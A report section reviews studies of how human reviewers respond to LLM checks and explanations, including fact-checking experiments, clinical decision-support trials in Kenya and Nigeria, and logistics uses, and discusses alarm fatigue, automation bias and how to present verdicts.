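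The experiment most similar to having an LLM approve plans used extracted facts instead. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge answers that an AI system had supposedly taken from three science articles. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation from an LLM. The researchers introduced this LLM as a different AI that would check the answer, but they had told it to justify every answer. It still sometimes objected to a wrong one.

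| Measure | Whole article | Three paragraphs | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Correct answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are estimates from the published accuracy and acceptance rates. With the explanations, people were much faster and no less confident, but they caught only about half as many wrong answers. This barely shows in overall accuracy because they also rejected fewer correct answers. The harm was mostly in answers that were lists or summaries. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, the three groups were about equally accurate.

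A check can still be worthwhile if it has this effect on people. Let $h$ be the share of faults that a reviewer finds without a check, and $h_a$ the share that the reviewer finds in faulty plans that the checker has approved. If the checker's detection rate is $d$ and staff correct every fault it flags, the check reduces the number of missed faults when

$$(1-d)(1-h_a) < 1-h$$

With $h$ = 74% and $h_a$ = 41%, as in the experiment, the checker has to catch more than 56% of faults to reduce the number missed. Checker A from the earlier example, which catches 80%, would cut the share of missed faults from 26% to 12%. Checker B, which catches 20%, would raise that share to 47%, so the company would be better off without it. If people stop reviewing approved plans altogether, $h_a$ is zero, and the checker has to catch more faults than people caught without it.

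These figures are only a guide. The participants were not professionals, and some explanations warned them about wrong answers, so a consistently wrong approval might mislead people more. The faults a checker misses may also be unusually hard for people to find. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is hard to verify, which is a concern for a roster with thousands of entries.

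Automation bias does not appear everywhere. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a clinical trial that tested whether physicians had copied an LLM's assessments. A classifier did no better than chance at distinguishing notes by physicians who had received the assessments from notes by physicians who had not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if the physicians had ignored the LLM.

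### Ignoring a correct alarm

The opposite problem is *alarm fatigue*, in which people who get too many warnings begin to dismiss them, including the correct ones. Even Checker A could cause this, since 70% of its alarms are false at a base rate of 5%.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, introduced AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to review clinicians' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), the tool shows a green mark if it finds no concern, a yellow bell that the clinician may open, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Early versions produced too many red alerts about incomplete patient histories, so Penda relaxed that criterion but still allowed red alerts for missing vital signs. In one faulty design, acknowledging an alert triggered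 another review of a half-written note, which could then raise another alert.

Penda considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. A company should likewise check a roster before staff see it. An earlier version of Penda's tool ran only when clinicians asked for it, and they used it in about 60% of visits.

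Penda's clinicians still disregarded a lot of good advice. In a randomized trial of the tool, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts. They rated 91.8% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

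Fatigue may not be the reason, because clinicians could also have been short of time or disagreed. Whatever the reason, a company can't assume that every correct flag leads to a corrected fault. A gate that holds the plan is harder to ignore than a pop-up, though staff can still learn to override it by habit. Asking them to give a reason for each override would at least leave a record to review. The experts examined only red alerts, so their ratings don't show how often the tool gave a green mark to a faulty plan.

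### When to show the verdict

Showing people an LLM's evidence without its verdict seems to be the safest way to present its findings. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), people judged whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different groups different parts of this output and compared the groups on the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least confident.

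When the AI fact-checker's verdict was right, people who saw only the search results and quotations, and not the verdict, improved from 71.3% to 79.3% accuracy. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for people working alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Also showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the verdict was right, but made them significantly less accurate than people working alone when it was wrong. Showing people an argument for each possible verdict neither helped nor harmed their accuracy.

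The groups rank in the same order as in Irons and colleagues' results, where people who saw retrieved paragraphs caught about twice as many errors as those who read an explanation. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers instead showed people an AI model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model's own answer was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Showing people two answers may therefore be another way to help them without misleading them, although this result comes from only 122 questions.

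For the late delivery to depot C, an evidence-only message would show clause 7.2, the arrival time and the receiving hours, and the stock controller would draw the conclusion. No single passage supports an approval, so the message would list the lines and clauses that the checker compared.

The benefit of evidence may not last. As the participants gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate overall. A company should therefore repeat its tests as its reviewers gain experience.

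The third option is to show the verdict after people have made their own decision. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues cite earlier research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI. But people may still use the advice poorly, as *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) shows. In this study, 21 health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, wrote care plans for 660 patients, read an LLM's comments and then revised the plans. A physician examined each patient separately and later compared the two versions, usually without knowing which was which.

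The health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients and the diagnoses for 41%, and they said the LLM had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered this by only 0.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Slightly fewer plans lacked a necessary medicine, but the number of tests with no clinical use rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

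The LLM made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Writing their own plan first had evidently not enabled them to filter out bad advice. Because every health worker wrote a plan before seeing the LLM's advice, the study can't show whether they would have done worse seeing the advice first.

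The result also depended on who judged the plans. In 59 selected cases, academic doctors who read only the notes found that the share of plans with errors was 15.8 percentage points lower among the revised plans. The physicians who had seen those patients found a drop of 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The academics may have been better at recognizing long-term risks, as Abaluck and colleagues acknowledge. But an LLM can make a plan look more complete on paper without making it more suitable, so a company should compare approved plans with what happened when staff used them.

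A release gate could combine the approaches by having the reviewer see the relevant evidence and record a decision before seeing the checker's verdict. If the reviewer and the checker disagreed, a second person would decide. Nobody appears to have tested this sequence on an optimizer's plans. It would take more staff time than showing the verdict from the start, so a company might reserve it for plans where a mistake would have serious consequences.

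Having people decide only the doubtful cases also has some support. In the fact-checking study, the AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when a majority vote of unaided people decided the 280 sentences the AI was least certain about, and to 91.3% when those people also saw the evidence. This worked because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. The approach would not catch a mistake like Claude Sonnet 5.5's missing distance correction if the model was confident about it.

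### Reports from working systems

The largest field studies of an LLM check come from Penda's clinics, where clinicians rather than optimizers write the treatment plans. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without the LLM tool, AI Consult. Independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. When GPT-4.1 graded the same kind of records, the reductions were 19% and 22%, so a company that uses one LLM to evaluate another may overestimate the benefit.

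The later randomized trial covered 103 clinicians and 9,347 patients in its main analysis. Experts were more likely to judge a treatment plan appropriate if the clinician had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. This result is compatible with a modest benefit or none. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and the LLM cost about four cents per patient.

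There seem to be no comparable field reports of an LLM checking an optimizer's plans in logistics, energy or staffing. In radiotherapy, MedPhysBench tested models without human reviewers, and the LLaMA-4 evaluator ran on stored plans, so neither shows how clinicians would respond to an LLM's verdict.

Reports from logistics mostly describe LLMs that explain plans. *How Generative AI Improves Supply Chain Management* (Menache, Pathuri and colleagues, 2025) discusses a system that Microsoft uses to manage the supply of hardware to its data centres. The paper's summary reports that the system cut decision times from days to minutes, but gives no error rates. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues) describes the underlying problem as the time planners spend understanding and explaining what optimization tools recommend.

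Venkatachalam (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models with Network Optimization*, describes a retailer's system with the same purpose, in which an optimizer moves stock between distribution centres and an LLM explains the transfers to analysts, managers and executives. The reported saving of \$394,734 is the difference in cost with and without the optimizer's transfers in a simulation where the researcher deliberately created a shortage at one centre. It does not measure whether the LLM would catch a bad plan.

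The explanation may be inconsistent. In it, a projected shortfall reaches 1,141 units by week 38, but transfers of 294 units restore a positive stock. If 1,141 is the shortfall in that week, the transfers would cover only about a quarter of it. The 1,141 figure may instead be a total over several weeks, but a planner couldn't tell from the summary.

A company that already uses an LLM check could measure its effect on reviewers fairly cheaply by hiding the verdict for a random share of plans. It could then compare how many faults reviewers find, how many sound plans they reject and how long they take with and without the verdict. To learn what happens after a false approval, it would need enough plans with known faults in both groups, including faults the checker misses.
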